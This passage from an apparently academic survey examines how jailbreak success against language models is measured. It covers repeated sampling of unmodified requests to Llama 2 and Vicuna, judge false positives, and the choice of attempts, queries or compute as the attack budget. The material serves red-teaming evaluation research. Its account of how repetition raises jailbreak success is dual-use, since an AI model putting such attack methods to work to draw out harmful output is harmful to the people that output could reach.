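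They also sent each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times to Llama 2, a language model from 2023, with a setting that made the responses highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges of success, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from repetition.

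Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 50 requests to Vicuna, another older model. The first method succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The second method also went from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

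### Errors in judging success

An image attack succeeds if the predicted label is wrong, which a program can check exactly. Deciding whether a text is harmful takes a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues show how errors by this judge affect the measured rate:

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successes the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose α is 50% for two models. If TPR is 90% and FPR is 30% on the first model's responses, the measured success rate is 60%. If TPR is 76% and FPR is 16% on the second model's responses, the measured rate is 46%. The first model looks less safe, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

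More attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless responses as successes and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 64% of requests after 50 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but 50% when a language model was the judge.

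### Attempts, queries and compute as the horizontal axis

Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of repeated requests. There are at least three possible axes for such a curve:

| Axis | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Responses that could count as successes | Computation used to prepare each input |
| Queries | All passes through the tested model | Other models that write or score inputs |
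| Compute | All processing by all models | Human work |

The choice of unit can greatly change an attack's measured budget. One method in that study considered 512 candidates in each of 250 steps before requesting a single response, so it made one attempt but searched 128,000 candidates. Attempts are a natural unit when a company limits how often each user can send a request. Compute is fairer when the attacker has a copy of the model, but it is harder to reproduce on different hardware. Queries also need a precise definition, because a language model usually makes a separate forward pass for each word or part of a word it writes, so one response could count as one query or many.

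All three axes measure effort, so the result resembles Dong and colleagues' attack-strength curve more than an accuracy-perturbation curve. Some features of the accuracy-perturbation curve still carry over. If a request stays broken after its first success, the success curve cannot fall as attempts increase. Two curves can still cross. The number of attempts to first success replaces the distance, and the area above the success curve corresponds to the area under the accuracy curve.

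A perturbation budget defines a set of inputs, and a mathematical proof can sometimes cover the whole set. Replacing that budget with a limit of fifty attempts loses this property, because the inputs tried then depend on the attack. False positives can also inflate the success rate, so one minus that rate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on robustness.

The check at the right-hand end of the curve also stops working for language models. For image classifiers, a curve that flattens above zero accuracy is a sign of a faulty attack. But Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unlimited attacks on language models could fail without considerable manual work. A flat end could therefore mean either a safe model or a weak attack.

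### The case for keeping a crude norm

Once a study states the pixel scale and how it counts colour channels, anyone with the two images will compute the same ℓp norm, without needing a judge or a particular neural network. Rando and colleagues call robustness within an ℓp limit a necessary but not sufficient condition, and one that allows quantitative comparisons. A model that fails on tiny pixel changes has a real weakness, although passing the test doesn't show that it can handle rotations or stickers.

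How much the human studies count against norms depends on what the limit is for. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish two purposes: keeping an attack realistic, for example by making it hard to notice, and giving researchers a well-defined test. The studies undermine ε as a measure of visibility, but they do not make it less useful as a fixed test condition. RobustBench can compare models submitted years apart because its limits and the trained networks stay the same. Rando and colleagues note that developers can change many language models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat a measurement even with the same inputs and number of attempts.
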